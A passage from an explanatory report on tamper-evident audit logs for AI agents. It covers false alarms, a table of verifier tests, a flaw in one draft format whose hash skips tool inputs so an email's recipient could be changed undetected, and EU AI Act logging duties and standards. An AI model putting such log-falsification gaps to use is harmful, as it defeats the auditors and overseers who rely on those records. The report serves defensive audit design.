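A crash can explain a half-written last line. But if the service writes entries to disk before it contacts the witnesses, a crash can't explain a log that ends before the last checkpoint. After a restart, the logger should save the damaged line separately and add an entry about the interruption. Sharif's draft standard requires such an entry.

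**Parallel tool calls and clock corrections** can make a log fail under Sharif's rules even if nobody has tampered with it. The draft forbids two entries with the same predecessor in one session, which parallel calls can produce, and requires that times never run backwards. Suppose the laptop's clock is two minutes fast and the operating system corrects it between two of the office agent's actions. The second action's entry will appear to be about 106 seconds earlier than the first, and under the draft the verifier must report a critical integrity error. The logger can prevent the confusion by also recording the time since the computer started, which a clock correction doesn't change.

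**A new key** can trigger the same alarm as an attack. TYPO3's vault protects its record of the latest entry with a key derived from a master key. If an administrator changes the master key without renewing that protection, the vault reports a critical error, just as it would for a forged record. An authorised deletion of the whole log also looks like an attack until an administrator runs a reset command, which leaves an entry in the new log.

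Deleting a single entry can cause a false alarm under Sharif's draft. The marker that replaces the entry keeps the original signature, but that signature covers the deleted content, so a verifier that follows the draft's steps will find it invalid.

Separating these problems in the alerts also helps. TYPO3 uses four codes for signs of tampering and others for failed deliveries or missing settings, so a company can wake someone at night only for possible tampering. Under the approach in the toolmaker's post, every gap or broken signature counts as a hard failure. That is safer for a single disputed log, but with hundreds of laptops, staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

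### Damage copies on purpose

An engineer should test the verifier before a dispute arises, using a copy of the log, a test key and a separate name with the witnesses. If a test sent a false checkpoint under the real log's name, the witnesses might refuse the genuine log afterwards.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Change each field of entry 1,437 in turn | Failure every time |
| Change the address and recompute all later hashes | Local check passes, outside checkpoint fails |
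| Cut the log after entry 1,436 | Outside checkpoint fails |
| Restore the log and its keys from 14:36 | Counter or witness exposes the old copy |
| Turn off the logger for one email | Only the comparison with the mail records fails |
| Delete an hour of mail records | Undecidable |
| Cut the power during a write | Incomplete entry, no tampering alarm |
| Make 20 tool calls at once | One intact chain |
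| Set the clock back two minutes | Warning only |
| Replace the key by the agreed procedure, then without it | Accepted the first time, alarm the second |
| Update the logger | Old entries still verify |

The first test finds fields that the hash doesn't cover. Stone's format would fail it because the hash covers the entry number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Someone could change the email's recipient, and every hash and signature would still match. Stone nevertheless writes that the chain detects a change to any field.

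Zhao outlines a similar test for auditors but hasn't carried it out. The tester would take complete records containing known violations, delete fields, entries or the independent record, and sign the shortened log again. The score would include correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers, false accusations and the time per check.

A few successful runs are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If 60 harmless tests produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. In a company that checks 400 laptops once a day, that would mean 20 false alarms a day. The engineer should run the verifier on several weeks of ordinary logs before anyone relies on its alarms.

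### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, but its logging articles don't require tamper evidence. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must also help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or witnesses.

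Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use a system in their work, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The rule for providers is in Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the rule for deployers is in Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A firm with a high-risk agent therefore couldn't rely on Claude Code's default setting, which deletes most transcripts after 30 days.

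None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

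An office agent that sends contracts is probably not a high-risk system, but it could become part of one if the firm used it to select job applicants. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the private user has no such duty.

The toolmaker argues in the post that Article 12 really requires evidence a stranger can verify, even where its wording calls only for documentation. Keeping such evidence is good advice for anyone who expects a dispute, but the text doesn't support the claim that the law requires it. A contract or industry rules could separately require a firm to protect its logs. Birkholz and colleagues list such requirements for card payments and US federal cloud services.

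### Standards are still in progress

An international standard and its European version should provide more detail on logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. According to Zhao, it had been at the final-vote stage since August 28, 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 14, 2027 as the European version's planned publication date.

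The other, prEN 18229-1, is a European standard written with the AI Act in mind. It went out for comment in May 2026 and should appear on May 30, 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*). It isn't yet a harmonised standard, which would let companies that follow it presume they comply with the law. Smith (2026) stressed in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final as of June. The public summaries don't mention tamper evidence, so a firm should check the published texts before assuming that either standard requires it.

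One draft, the IETF's *AI Identity Management System* from September 2026, does require this. It covers how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions, and Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but it remains unfinished and creates no legal duty. Its seven minimum fields also omit details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the requirement without showing where the contract went.

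### Compare the exchange formats for agent logs

The formats from Sharif, Stone, and Birkholz and colleagues are all individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. In its standard notice, the IETF tells readers to cite Internet-Drafts only as "work in progress".

| Format | Useful feature | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, August 2026 | Shows whether each entry came before or after the action, and whether the agent or another program wrote it | The log has only hashes of inputs and outputs, so the firm must keep the originals elsewhere |
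| Stone, March 2026 | One file that an auditor can check offline | The hashes don't cover the recipient, and the public key comes from the sender |
| Birkholz and colleagues, February 2026 | Common structure for conversations from several vendors, with standard signatures | The signature covers the record as a whole, so it doesn't show when each entry was written |

Claims about legal compliance in such drafts need checking against the law. Sharif's version from August 19, 2026 still says that the AI Act's logging rules apply from August 2026, although the EU had postponed them in July. It also says that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards, but the final article has no such requirement. Birkholz and colleagues quote Article 12 as requiring "precise timestamps for each usage session". The article doesn't contain those words, although it does require start and end times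 for certain biometric systems. Stone calls AIVS a format that satisfies Article 19, but that article only requires providers to keep their logs.

For now, a firm should choose a format mainly for how easily its auditor can read it. It should treat each converted file as an export and keep the original log, because conversion changes the entries' bytes, so the existing checkpoints no longer match.
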